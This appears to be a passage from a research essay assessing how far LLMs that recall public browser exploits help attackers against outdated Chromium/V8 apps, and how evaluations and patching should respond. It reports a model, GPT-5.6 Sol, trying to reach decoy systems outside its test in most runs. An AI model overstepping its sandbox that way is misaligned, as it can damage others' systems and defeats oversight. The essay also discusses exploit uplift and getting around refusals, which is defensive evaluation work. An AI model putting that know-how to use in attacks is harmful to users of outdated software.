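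Rohlf (2024), in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, pointed out that the agent could search the web during the test, so it didn't need to memorise anything. He found public exploits for 11 of the flaws. Most were only a few lines long, and the US government's vulnerability database linked to them. He concluded that GPT-4 was "seamlessly joining existing content and code snippets", which is useful automation but no sign that it could develop an exploit. He warned against assuming that only AI can do something because AI can do it.

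Rohlf also tested GPT-4 on one of the flaws, giving it the official description but no internet access. It failed because the description left out a detail that the public exploits contained. This was one person's test of one flaw, but Fang and colleagues should have run the same test on all 15. They withheld their prompts at OpenAI's request and did not publish the agent's output, so outsiders couldn't check whether the agent had copied the public exploits.

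The drop from 87 to 7 percent doesn't settle the question, because an agent learns from a description what to search for as well as what to attack. Without descriptions, GPT-4 still identified the right flaw in five cases, a third of the total, but exploited only one of them. That fits Rohlf's explanation, although the descriptions may also have contained technical details that the agent had not worked out. In the abstract of its next paper, which Schneier reprinted in *Using LLMs to Exploit Vulnerabilities*, the team acknowledges that such agents did poorly on real flaws they had not been told about. Gregory (2024) interviewed the researcher Shanchieh Yang, who preferred to think of the models as a "co-pilot" that needs human instructions.

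Despite these doubts, *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) repeats the 87 percent figure without mentioning the web search. It also says that commercial vulnerability scanners scored zero, but Fang and colleagues used two open-source tools, which can't test for several of the flaws.

Rohlf's conclusion was probably right for GPT-4 but no longer holds for the best models. Anthropic has since run a test close to the one he asked for, described in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026). The test gave models the fixes for 18 flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, but not the developers' tests or internet access. Claude Mythos Preview wrote working exploits for eight flaws, Claude Opus 4.8 for two, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 for one each. Heelan reports in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation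 with LLMs* that agents exploited an unpublished flaw in QuickJS, a small JavaScript engine, mostly in under an hour and for about $30 per run.

These models worked out exploits themselves, but Rohlf's description of GPT-4 still fits a model that can only recall. The remaining question is how much an attacker gains from software that combines existing pieces.

### Having the code and making it work

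Attackers can find the code with a search engine, but a model can help them understand it. One of GPT-4's two failures in the 2024 test involved a security notice in Chinese, which Fang and colleagues thought might have confused the agent. When Rohlf pasted the notice into GPT-4, it explained both the text and the code in detail. He meant to show that the flaw was easy, but a novice who found the notice through a search engine might not have understood it.

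The attacker then has to match an exploit to a build. A model that can recall when each bug appeared and when Google fixed it can suggest a shortlist, which saves some reading. But it can't recall anything newer than its training data, and version numbers can be misleading, so the attacker still has to test each candidate on the build. Choosing well is hard even for models that can do more than recall. In the April experiment, Pedhapati had to pick the bug for Claude.

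Most exploits then need repair. A model that only recalls exploits may be able to correct build-specific values if it has a copy of the build and a debugger. When a technique no longer works, the model can suggest another, but without identifying why the first one failed. It therefore helps most with exploits that already nearly fit the target build.

Not everyone who can deliver an exploit can also adapt one. The BlueMoon groups could deliver malware but relied on ready-made exploits from a kit, and Pedhapati needed a friend's help with V8 for the 2022 talk. People like these could benefit from a model that can recall the standard techniques, though a model is less useful to attackers who have access to a kit, as the BlueMoon groups did.

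Exploitation statistics also suggest that public code helps some attackers more than others. The research firm Cyentia found that attackers were up to seven times as likely to exploit a vulnerability if exploit code for it was public. When the code came in a ready-to-run form, such as a module for the hacking tool Metasploit, the share of vulnerabilities exploited rose from 3.7 to 37.1 percent. Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7* reports nearly 15 times as much overall exploitation activity for vulnerabilities with public code as for those without it.

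The tenfold difference associated with packaging suggests that attackers need more than a search result, but it is only a correlation. People who write Metasploit modules tend to choose flaws that are easy to exploit and common in large organisations, and attackers prefer those too, so the true effect of packaging is probably smaller. The data are also older than today's models.

A model could also reduce the work of attacking many targets, but only if the targets differ. An exploit for one build of Discord works on every computer with that build and the same operating system, so an attacker needs no model to go from one victim to thousands. A model would help someone attack 20 apps with 20 different engines, because a human would have to repeat days of tedious work for each app, while several agents could work on different apps at the same time.

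This saving is easy to overestimate. Fang and colleagues calculated that GPT-4 cost $8.80 per successful exploit, compared with $25 for a human expert who earns $50 an hour and needs 30 minutes. But if the exploit is a few lines long and comes up in the first search result, the expert may need only ten minutes, which costs $8.33. Porting a V8 exploit takes much longer, so an agent could save more labour there.

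### A worked example with invented numbers

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose an attacker has an exploit for one V8 bug and a list of 1,000 computers, each running an app with its own copy of V8. The bug is present on 40 percent of them, or 400. Of those, 30 percent, or 120, lack a further barrier that would stop the exploit, such as the renderer sandbox. The attacker can get hostile JavaScript into the app on 5 percent of those 120, or six computers.

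A novice succeeds against 10 percent of reachable targets without the model and 50 percent with it, so the expected number of compromised computers rises from 0.6 to 3.0. An expert's success rate rises from 80 to 85 percent, and the expected number rises from 4.8 to 5.1. The increase is eight times as large for the novice, but an expert without the model is still expected to compromise more computers than a novice with it.

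The calculation behind both results is:

added compromises = targets × share with the bug × share without the barrier × share within reach × (success rate with the model − success rate without it)

In this version, the model changes only the success rate, so it adds nothing if any other factor is zero. The table changes one assumption about the novice's situation at a time.

| Invented case | Reachable targets | Expected compromises without the model | With the model | Added |
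|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 6 | 0.6 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| A search engine alone gives the novice a 40% success rate | 6 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| A ready-made tool gives the novice a 50% success rate | 6 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| The exploit needs a repair that the model can't make | 6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Every build has the further barrier | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The novice can reach only 0.5% of the vulnerable computers | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
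| The app opens strangers' links, so the novice can reach 50% | 60 | 6 | 30 | 24 |

The objection that the code is already public corresponds to the rows for the search engine and the ready-made tool. It is correct if the novice would have done nearly as well without the model. The success rate "without the model" must therefore be that of a novice who has a search engine and any freely available tools. Otherwise, the model would get credit for help the novice could have got from those sources.

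The same model adds 0.24 compromises in one of the last two rows and 24 in the other. How easily an attacker can reach the vulnerable engine therefore matters at least as much as the model's recall.

An average of three compromises can also describe very different outcomes. If all six reachable computers have the same build and settings, the exploit will tend to work on all of them or none, so the novice's chance of compromising at least one rises from 10 to 50 percent. If the six builds are unrelated and each attempt is independent, that chance rises from 47 to 98 percent.

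For the expert, speed may matter more than the success rate. If the model let the expert work through 5,000 computers in the time that 1,000 took before, 30 would be within reach instead of six, and the expected number of compromises would rise from 4.8 to 25.5, a much larger gain than the novice's. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) allows for this by separately estimating four factors that a model could raise: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes, the chance of success and the damage.

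### What trials with people have found

DFRLab's *Hacking with AI* (2024) describes an early experiment, run in June 2023, in which only four people played hacking games with either ChatGPT or Google Search. Three of them had never written code. ChatGPT helped novices produce working code and commands faster, but they had trouble noticing when it was wrong. That matters for exploits too, because a novice might have believed DeepSeek's false claims of success in Jaiswal's test.

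In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues gave 38 novices eight simple hacking tasks to attempt with either AI-generated code or only the internet, which is the comparison needed to test the public-code objection. Participants got 0.88 steps further on average with the code (95 percent confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71), but an analysis that treated each task as one result found no significant difference.

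The weaker participants gained the most, closing nearly half of the gap to the top performers. Some of that may be chance, since people who do unusually badly on one task tend to do better on the next, with or without help. Still, the study is modest evidence that novices benefit from ready-made code even when they can search the internet.

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), a study for the UK's AI Security Institute, reports the largest trial, which found less benefit from AI. The trial randomly assigned 157 people to work on hacking challenges with or without AI models from 2025. On the easiest series of challenges, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical backgrounds. Most of the differences in completion were not statistically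 significant. Almost nobody finished the harder series, with or without AI.

The novices in this trial gained most at the beginning. The researchers think AI gave them some basic skills and the motivation to continue, roughly what one would expect from a model that explains known material well. Half of the participants with AI also had a model refuse a request. An open-weight model with its safeguards removed would not have slowed them down this way.

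The result soon became outdated. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent that can run commands itself, with Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers wrote simple prompts that drew on no real security knowledge, and they intervened only when a program got stuck.

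They conclude that unskilled people can probably already exploit many unpatched systems, or will be able to very soon. That is plausible for simple flaws, but no novices took part in the second test, and nobody was defending the targets. In one case, a model also used progress that another model had left on the target. Opus 4.6 still needed an expert's help to exploit Chrome 138, so success in these challenges doesn't carry over to V8.

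In the NeuroGrid hacking contest, about 73 percent of the 120 teams that used AI agents solved at least one challenge, compared with 46 percent of the 958 teams that did not use them. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that the advantage was largest among lower-ranked teams. But IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports large gains for experienced teams and weaker outcomes for less skilled ones. The organisers did not assign teams to the two groups at random, so we can't tell from the contest how much of the difference came from AI.

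### Who would gain most?

Murray and colleagues modelled nine kinds of attack, by attackers ranging from amateurs to the best-equipped states, and found that AI did not consistently help either weaker or stronger attackers more. Their figures come from estimates by human experts and simulated AI experts, and they advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The estimates for the number of attackers and attempts varied much more than those for the chance of success. For products with outdated Chromium, the number of attackers and attempts is also what is least known.

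Novices have the most room to improve their success rate, but they are the least able to deliver an exploit or notice a model's mistakes. A recalled exploit is most useful to them when a target is easy to reach, such as a server that opens any URL users submit. Otherwise, they would probably do better with a fake login page.

Criminal groups seem better placed to benefit. Many already know how to send malicious links, control infected computers and make money from stolen data, but may lack someone who understands browser engines. A model that can recall an exploit and update its values could do part of that person's work, at least for old engines without the V8 sandbox. But these groups can also buy exploits or logins, and the absence of known criminal campaigns against Electron apps suggests they have had little reason to use V8 exploits.

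Commercial spyware vendors already employ exploit developers, so recalled code gives them almost nothing new. They could save some time by having a model keep old exploits working on many versions of an app.

States with their own experts are in a similar position, but not every state has them. Government-backed groups have reused other people's exploits before, and a less capable agency might use a model to do the same. Anthropic reports that the most dangerous users of its models stand out for the software they build around a model, which lets it carry out several stages of an attack with little human input. An organised group can therefore get more from a weak model than a novice can, for example by automatically testing each exploit on real builds and discarding the model's false claims of success.

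A model that can only recall exploits would probably be most useful to people who can deliver an attack and run a debugger but don't know V8. It may save them days of work on an old build that closely resembles the one in a published exploit. It would help a complete beginner less than the jump from 10 to 50 percent in the example suggests, because the open models most likely to be limited to recall have not finished a V8 exploit even with an expert's hints.

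### The experiment nobody seems to have run

No controlled study appears to have tested whether novices are better at adapting a public browser exploit to an older build with a model than with only a search engine. Hacktron's experiments had expert users and no comparison group, and the trials with novices used simpler tasks. Xiao and colleagues write that a lone operator with "no specialized expertise" can now turn a month's fixes into exploits, but they tested models in a setup that specialists had built, with the safeguards off.

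*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) notes that safety tests rarely measure what a model adds to conventional tools, partly because researchers can't ethically let people carry out real attacks. Ethics is less of an obstacle for V8, since participants could attack a copy of an old engine without endangering anyone. Time is a bigger problem, because participants in the 157-person trial had eight hours for the challenges, while the V8 exploit for Element took days. Researchers would also have to teach beginners to attack browsers. Biology researchers face similar concerns, but *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) still compared novices with AI to novices with only the internet on computer-based tasks, and the novices with AI did clearly better.

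Even a good trial would supply only the success rates in the worked example. Nobody has published reliable figures for how many vulnerable embedders an outsider can reach, or how many attackers try a known V8 exploit on one and give up. If many gave up because the exploit didn't fit the target, a model that helps them solve that problem could lead to far more attacks. If most fail because they can't get their code into the app, the model would change very little.

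## How should a safety assessment treat a model that can only recall?

In one ExploitBench task, GPT-6 Astra received the description and fix for a V8 bug, CVE-2023-6702, but failed to write a working exploit for it. It then recalled another V8 bug in the same build, CVE-2024-0517, and used that one to run code instead. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cites this case as a reason to suspect the model's perfect score on the benchmark is inflated.

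Astra failed to exploit the bug it was given, so its score doesn't show that it can exploit any bug it receives. But its exploit for another bug worked, and a product with the same engine would have contained that bug too. An assessor would be wrong to dismiss the exploit as memorised, because an attacker who targets an outdated embedder can choose among its bugs. The model's failure on one doesn't matter to the attacker if it succeeds on another.

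ExploitBench gives full credit for a bug if the model gets its code to run, even through a different bug, as happened here. ExploitGym would have counted the same attempt as a failure, because its judges reject exploits that use an unintended bug or reproduce a public exploit. Both rules are reasonable, but full credit for a bug on ExploitBench doesn't show that the model can exploit that bug.

### Why one score is not enough

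Testers who want to know whether a model can do harm now have to leave in everything it could have memorised, because real products contain old bugs and real attackers use old exploits. A separate test with that material removed is needed to find out whether the model can adapt.

Suppose two models each attempt ten old bugs and ten new ones. One exploits eight old bugs and no new ones, and the other exploits four of each, so both score 40 percent. The first is more dangerous to people who use a chat program with an old engine, but only the second can attack people who keep Chrome up to date.

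Astra's published scores also depend heavily on the test. The model scored 100 percent on ExploitBench and 39 percent on recent V8 bugs, and the security vendor Penligent lists its ExploitGym score as 42.4 percent. The tests differ in much more than how far memory can help, so the gaps between the scores don't measure recall. But someone who saw only one score could still badly misjudge the model.

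### Choosing builds and bugs

A better test would use copies of a few real products with engines of different ages. One might have an engine from before the V8 sandbox, another an engine from 2023, when the sandbox was still unfinished, and a third an engine about nine months old. The newest supported version would serve as a baseline. Each copy should keep the product's own settings, because a missing renderer sandbox can matter more than the engine's age. The results would show how outdated a product has to be before the model can attack it.

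The copies must run on machines with no outside connection. OpenAI built a simulated version of ExploitGym with decoy targets in the surrounding infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to reach the decoys in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did. A model that takes such shortcuts can damage other people's systems, and its score becomes meaningless.

For each copy of Chromium, testers need old bugs with a public exploit, old bugs without one, and bugs that became public only after the model's training data ended. Comparing the model's results on the two groups of old bugs shows roughly how much a memorised exploit helps. Comparing its results on the new bugs and on the old bugs without public exploits shows how much it helps to have read about a bug at all, for example in a discussion of the fix.

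Testers can use the same build for old and new bugs, because researchers often discover a bug long after it entered the code. CVE-2026-5873, the bug in Hacktron's April experiment, became public in 2026 but was already in Chromium 138, from 2025. Testers could give a model whose training data ended before 2026 both this bug and an older one in the same copy of Chromium 138. The barriers and memory layout would then be identical for both bugs.

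The groups should also contain similar types of bugs, since WebAssembly type confusions have been much easier for some models than compiler bugs. A specialist should first write a private exploit for every bug that lacks a public one. Otherwise, a model could fail because nobody can exploit the bug.

### With and without the published exploit

Each model should attempt the same bugs under three conditions: with no reference material, with a searchable collection of saved web pages, and with the text of a public exploit given to it directly. Saved pages are better than the live web because they are the same in every run and the machine can stay offline.

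The difference between the first two conditions shows how much searching helps the model. If the model does just as well without the pages, it can either recall their contents or work them out, and testing it on the new bugs helps distinguish the two. If it succeeds only when given the exploit text, it recalls the exploit poorly but can still use it. To an attacker with an internet connection, that model would be almost as useful as one that recalled the exploit. The 2024 dispute over GPT-4 arose partly because nobody had made this comparison.

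A model that relies on memory alone can't help with bugs published after its training cutoff. If the cutoff was a year ago, a product three months behind Chrome is fairly safe from the model's recall, because most of the product's unfixed bugs are newer than the cutoff. Web access removes this protection, so a test without it could make a recall-only model look harmless against any product that is only slightly out of date.

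### Breaking the recipe

The testers then change the build so that the known exploit fails but the bug remains. A small change alters only values the exploit depends on, such as the distances between fields in memory. A larger change moves the bug to another engine version or processor. The hardest change blocks a technique that the public exploit needs but leaves an alternative that a specialist has confirmed.

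A model that only repeats an exploit should fail after the smallest change to the build. A model that can measure and correct values should still succeed after that change, and one that can adapt should sometimes succeed even when a technique is blocked. Each changed build should be tested alongside an unchanged copy, with the same time limit and number of attempts.

OpenAI's browser test of Astra included a similar task. The experts only supervised for safety and checked results, and could not suggest ideas. Astra had a working attack after 29 hours, but the experts then found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the defences in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. This is good evidence that Astra can adapt an exploit, but the exploit was its own, and a test of recall should start from someone else's.

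### Adding people

To measure uplift, testers need to randomly assign people to work with or without the model, because tests of the model alone can't show how much it helps them. Both groups need a search engine and the usual free tools. The best participants would be people who can use a debugger but don't know V8, plus a separate group of novices. The debugger users seem likely to gain the most from the model's recall.

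A trial needs more participants to detect a smaller effect. By the usual statistical standards, it would take about 20 people in each group to detect an increase in the success rate from 10 to 50 percent, and about 200 in each group to detect an increase from 10 to 20 percent. The larger trial is hardly realistic for work that may last several days. A small trial would provide more information if it recorded how far each person got and how many hours each stage took, rather than only counting finished exploits.

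Assessors should also test the model alone on the same tasks. If it does as well alone as with a person, the person's skill matters little, and one attacker could run many copies. If it succeeds only with help, the attacker's time limits how many products they can target.

A safety assessment should separately compare a model's results with and without safeguards. Wang and colleagues report that OpenAI's default filters blocked GPT-5.5 before it took any action in 88.2 percent of ExploitGym tasks. Astra completed 2.4 percent of requests for demonstration exploits in its normal configuration and 92 percent with the access that OpenAI gives to vetted defenders. A developer should test with the filters on to learn what an ordinary customer can do. It should test an open-weight model without them, because anyone who downloads the model can avoid them. In either case, testers should count refusals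 separately from failures.

### What different results would mean

| Result | Likely meaning | Who is at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits old bugs, but fails after a small change to the build | The model repeats known exploits | Users of products that closely match a published exploit's target |
| Exploits old bugs even after small changes, but no new bugs | The model recalls exploits and can repair them | Users of many outdated products |
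| Fails from memory, but succeeds with the exploit text | The model follows instructions well and remembers little | The same users, if the attacker can search the web |
| Exploits new bugs without reference material | The model can adapt | Users of outdated products, and anyone slow to install a fix |
| Succeeds alone, but people do no better with it than with a search engine | The search engine was enough, or people used the model badly | Depends on whether attackers can run it without help |
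| Fails alone, but people do better with it | The model works as an assistant | Users of products that skilled attackers can already reach |

These readings assume that the groups of bugs are equally difficult. A model can fail on new bugs because they are harder, so a developer should not decide how to treat a model based on a single row. The second row describes the most dangerous model that someone could still dismiss as "recall only".

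### What existing benchmarks leave out

No published benchmark covers all of this. ExploitBench doesn't test whether an exploit works when the attacker doesn't know which version the target runs, or whether it can avoid security software, and Lee and Brumley warn against treating the scores as a rate of successful attacks. Uncertainty about the version matters less for a desktop app, which an attacker can download and study, than for a server like PostHog's, where an exploit that had worked in the lab stalled.

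Excluding known exploits can make a model look less dangerous than it is. The gap between the targets a model broke into and those that counted is proportionally largest for some weaker models. GLM 5.1 broke into 11 targets, of which four counted, and Claude Opus 4.6 broke into 36, of which 15 counted. The gap doesn't measure recall alone, but anyone running one of the 11 programs GLM 5.1 broke into would have had an intruder, whether or not the break-in counted.

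Wang and colleagues had good reasons for their rule, which lets them compare models on the same bug and helps defenders judge how serious that bug is. The larger number is the better starting point for estimating present risk, though their targets are not a sample of software in use.

Developers also drop tests that have become too easy. OpenAI has retired two that it used for its lower danger level, including one based on known vulnerabilities in web applications. The strongest models had reached the top of the scale, so the results no longer distinguished between them. The tests may still be useful for weaker models, which are most likely to depend on recall.

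OpenAI makes sensible use of ExploitBench in one of its procedures, even though the benchmark's scores are inflated. When someone finds a way around Astra's refusals, testers run the benchmark to see whether the model can still write exploits when that method is used. The model may have seen the bugs before, but that doesn't matter here because a recalled exploit is as useful to an attacker as an original one.

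The simplest improvement would be to report known and new vulnerabilities separately. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports that OpenAI's specialised security model helped write working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, of which 588 were previously unknown. The other 360 were presumably already known. This breakdown is much more informative than the total, though it doesn't show how many of the 360 exploits the model had seen before.

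### Irregular's tests on current software

FrontierCyber, Irregular's benchmark on real software and hardware, gives a model only a goal, such as reading a protected file, and the model has to work out how to achieve it. In Irregular's latest results, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

A test against current products with their normal defences is closer to a real attack than a benchmark that supplies the bug and its fix. The makers of these products have usually fixed the well-known flaws, so a model that could only recall known exploits would probably score very low, although some challenges can be solved with a known vulnerability. That score would accurately measure the model's threat to up-to-date software, but we could infer almost nothing from it about the threat to a messenger with a three-year-old engine.

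Scores from Irregular's assessments are comparable only if they come from the same version of the challenge set. The same model, Sol, solved 19 of 197 challenges (10 percent) in the earlier assessment and 34 of 226 (15 percent) in the later one, but Irregular had changed the set in between. Irregular's difficulty ratings are predictions, and they don't match the results very well. Sol solved 14 percent of the challenges rated easy and 17 percent of those rated hard. Astra solved 63 percent of the easy ones, 30 percent of the medium ones and 39 percent of the hard ones.

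In one challenge, Astra found a new flaw in a common browser's JavaScript engine and used it to run code. Irregular had switched off the browser's content sandbox and notes that a complete attack would normally need another exploit. This is an important limitation for ordinary browser users, but the test conditions are much more realistic for an Electron app whose developers have turned off the renderer sandbox.

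In Irregular's other useful test, Sol worked from a newly published fix. It had a working exploit five hours after the fix appeared, and the fixed version came out four days later. Sol could not have recalled the flaw, but its attack depended on public information. Testers could try the same method on embedders by installing an app's latest release, giving the model the V8 fixes that the app still lacks, and measuring how long an exploit takes.

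Irregular could add older releases of the same products to FrontierCyber to learn more about recall. If a model solved many more challenges on the old releases, testers could check whether it had used published flaws. They could then estimate the danger from outdated software, which they can't do by testing only current versions.

### Does recall count under OpenAI's thresholds?

AI developers use tests like these to decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for cybersecurity. A model reaches the High level if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating complete operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or "the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities".

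A model is rated Critical if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of "all severity levels" in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them. It is also rated Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. A model that can only recall could never meet either condition, however many outdated products it could attack, because both require it to find or devise something new.

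It is less clear whether such a model reaches High. Moving known exploits to many different apps takes days of skilled work for each, and a model that did this cheaply would remove that bottleneck. A known V8 bug in a popular chat program could also be called operationally relevant. But the second example mentions discovery as well as exploitation. Finding a known bug in a particular product could count as discovery, since neither its maker nor its users may realise it is there, but the word could also be reserved for flaws that nobody has reported.

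OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which makes the strict reading more plausible. The recorded attacks on outdated embedders are far below that scale. A self-spreading exploit in a messenger with hundreds of millions of users might reach it, and one of the scenarios in Astra's system card is such an exploit against a widely deployed system. If the messenger's engine were old, known bugs could be enough to build one.

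The framework also has a "net new" criterion, which resembles the objection that the code is already public. OpenAI tracks a category of risk only if the same attacker could not already cause the harm, at the same scale and cost, with existing tools such as those available in 2021. The attackers who exploited WeChat in 2021 used public code, so that attack would not be net new. The same attack could be net new if it were carried out by people without their skills or against many more products. OpenAI applies this criterion to whole categories of risk rather than to individual models, so it doesn't settle how to rate a model that can only recall.

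For biological weapons, the High level includes a comparison between what a novice can do with the model and with the tools of 2021. The cybersecurity level has no such comparison, which may be why OpenAI's published evidence on Astra consists of benchmarks and expert tests rather than trials with novices. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* comes closer to addressing the concern about recall. It lists "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" as one way a model could enable attacks, but it covers only large, sophisticated attacks.

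These definitions may soon change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was revising the framework in August. It was still using both levels in November, when it rated GPT-6 Cyber Critical. Another developer's threshold, quoted in the previous section, is clearer because it excludes recall.

The ambiguity has little practical effect for OpenAI's leading models. The company had already rated GPT-5.6 Sol High, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and Astra is rated Critical. The stronger safeguards apply to recalled exploits as well as new ones. It matters more for weaker models, which might stay below High because they can't discover anything new, even if they could attack old software. But OpenAI's thresholds don't apply to other companies' open-weight models, which are the most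 likely to be limited to recall.

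## What reduces the risk, and can patching keep up?

When Chromium's developers publish a fix for a V8 bug, attackers can start writing an exploit, and the makers of other products can start preparing an update. A simple way to measure the danger is to count the days between a working exploit and the user's update:

exposure = update time − exploit time, or zero if the update comes first

Both times start on the day the fix becomes public. The figures in this table are invented.

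| | Exploit takes 60 days | Exploit takes 3 days |
|---|---|---|
| Product updated after 90 days | 30 days | 87 days |
| Product updated after 7 days | 0 days | 4 days |

The faster exploit adds 57 days of exposure for users of the slow product and four for users of the fast one. Users of the slow product are then exposed for 87 of the 90 days, so an attacker who could write exploits instantly would add only three more.

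Three days is a realistic figure for a strong model, since GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra took that long in Pedhapati's July experiment. However, it almost certainly didn't have to get past the renderer sandbox. The groups using the BlueMoon exploit kit were slower, and the first known attack came 21 days after the V8 fix became public. Chrome users were then exposed for at least six days, until the fix reached Chrome's stable version. Users of a product that lagged 90 days behind the fix would have been exposed for 69 days.

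A model that can only recall exploits can't help with an attack until someone publishes one. Suppose that happens on day 30, and an attacker then needs five days to adapt the exploit to a particular product, or one day with the model's help. The model's help raises the slow product's exposure from 55 days to 59 and leaves the fast product's at zero. The model adds little here because most of the exposure comes from the published exploit and the late update.

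### What the formula leaves out

The formula covers only one bug, but Google regularly fixes new ones. Suppose an exploitable V8 bug becomes public every 30 days. Users of the fast product are exposed for four days out of every 30. Users of the slow product are always exposed, and they already were when exploits took 60 days, because each 30-day period of exposure began as the last one ended. With the faster exploit, an attacker can choose from about three bugs at any moment instead of one. For a badly outdated product, faster exploits therefore increase the attacker's choice of bugs more than the time users are exposed.

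An attack may also need several bugs, in which case the exploit isn't ready until every part of it works. If attackers find a bug before Google does, users are exposed before there is a fix to install.

How much harm exposure causes also depends on whether an attacker can get code into the product, what barriers stand in the way and whether anyone wants to attack it. The formula leaves these factors out, but some of the most useful countermeasures change them rather than the two times.

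### Getting a fixed engine to users sooner

Copying only the important fixes into an old engine is impractical for an app maker because there are so many fixes to assess. Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026) lists 370 security fixes in the first stable release of Chrome 151. An update on 1 December contained another 229, of which 21 were critical, according to PCQuest's *Chrome patches 229 security flaws*. Google says assessing one security report by hand used to take between five minutes and more than half an hour. At that rate, assessing the 370 fixes would take between 31 and more than 185 hours. Google now releases a new major version of Chrome every two weeks.

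Copying fixes into old code can also fail. Chromium's *Chrome Security FAQ* explains that a fix may not fit or may depend on a newer feature, and that a bug can look minor until it is too late. It says that following the latest stable version is less work in the long run. It also warns that a bug that is harmless in Chrome can be a security flaw in a product compiled from the same code with different settings. Chrome's release notes might never mention such a bug.

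To follow the stable version, developers of an Electron app must do a major upgrade every few months, with the broken features and testing described earlier. When Electron's maintainers moved to an eight-week release schedule, they acknowledged that some developers might have found even the previous 12-week schedule aggressive. Under the 12-week schedule, though, the Microsoft Store's limit on outdated engines could have excluded even apps on the newest Electron for about two weeks at a time.

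A store rule like this puts pressure on makers who would otherwise put off an upgrade. But a limit of two major versions, which made sense in 2021, is too strict for Chrome's new schedule. Electron now takes every fourth version of Chromium, so even an app on the newest Electron is three versions behind by the end of each cycle. If Microsoft still counts versions rather than weeks, it would have to reject such apps even though their makers had no newer Electron to upgrade to.

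Automatic updates shorten the last step, between the release of a fixed version and its installation. Hacktron recommends installing security updates without offering an "update later" button. However, a faulty release then reaches everyone quickly, and a restart can interrupt someone's work. Google has been trying to reduce these interruptions. Since version 150, Chrome on macOS has restarted by itself if an update is waiting and no windows are open. Google is also developing "dynamic patching", which would replace parts of the running browser, including the renderer.

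Makers of Electron apps can copy the first idea fairly easily, since many chat programs keep running after the user closes the window. Online games can go further and require the latest version to join a match, as Dota 2 does.

MOONSHINE's trick of offering victims an older engine is some evidence that an up-to-date one makes a difference to attackers.

Even a careful maker of an Electron app will find it hard to ship a fix before an exploit that is ready in three days, though. The BlueMoon fix took 27 days just to reach Chrome's stable version, and after that Electron's maintainers and the app's maker each need time to adopt and test it. Faster updates can cut exposure from months to weeks, but they can't reliably eliminate it.

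### Using the system's browser component

An app can display web pages with a component that Windows, macOS or Android provides, instead of including its own engine. The component receives updates separately from the apps that use it, so one update protects all of them on a device, including those their makers no longer maintain.

Moving an Electron app to such a component takes a lot of work. Pages may look or behave differently on each system, and developers have to replace everything they built on Node.js. Avoiding this work is one reason people choose Electron.

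The system's component can be outdated too, and Meta replaced it in Facebook's Android app partly for security reasons. The better choice depends on whether the app's maker or the system's maker updates more reliably. A large company with frequent releases may do better by shipping its own component, but a small team probably won't. Nobody seems to have measured the difference.

### Knowing which engines are in use

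Hacktron also advises companies to keep a list of the components they depend on and their versions, and says most teams don't have one. This is easy for desktop apps because anyone can read the engine version from the app, as Ali and colleagues did for their survey. A useful list would include full version numbers and whether the renderer sandbox is on. Servers take more effort because Chromium can be installed as part of another tool. PostHog's copy came with Playwright, a browser automation program.

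A list reduces exposure only if someone acts on it. PostHog already had plans to turn on the renderer sandbox when Jaiswal broke in.

### Limiting the damage when an update is late

The renderer sandbox, restrictions on outside content and isolated servers reduce the risk without an update, and they can help against bugs that nobody has fixed yet.

Turning on the renderer sandbox requires developers to rewrite some code. Code that opens files or starts programs has to move to the main process, and the window has to request these actions through messages. Sandboxed windows were also slow to start, but Electron (2026) reports that recent changes cut the startup time from about 230 to 130 milliseconds. Developers don't have to change their code to benefit, but they need a recent version of Electron.

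BlueMoon provides the best evidence of the sandbox's effect on real attacks, since the kit's V8 exploits alone were not enough on up-to-date Windows. The sandbox protects old products less, because sandbox escapes become public too.

Loading less untrusted content makes it harder for an attacker to reach the engine. Electron's security guide, *Sicherheit, native Fähigkeiten und Ihre eigene Verantwortung*, tells developers to restrict which pages and windows an app can open and to send other links to the user's browser. For displaying a website, it says "a browser will be a more secure option". Blocking new windows has almost no downside for an app that never needs them.

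Other apps need exceptions that attackers can use, such as the one for Discord's embedded video players. Some types of link can start programs, so developers have to check each link before passing it to the operating system. Most apps in Ali and colleagues' survey did not limit which pages could load.

Servers that render pages often can't restrict content, because their purpose is to open pages from strangers. Their operators can at least make sure that a successful attacker finds nothing valuable. If PostHog had rendered pages in a separate, short-lived container with no secrets and no access to internal systems, Jaiswal would have gained little more than control of a screenshot program. This setup takes some engineering work and adds another service to run.

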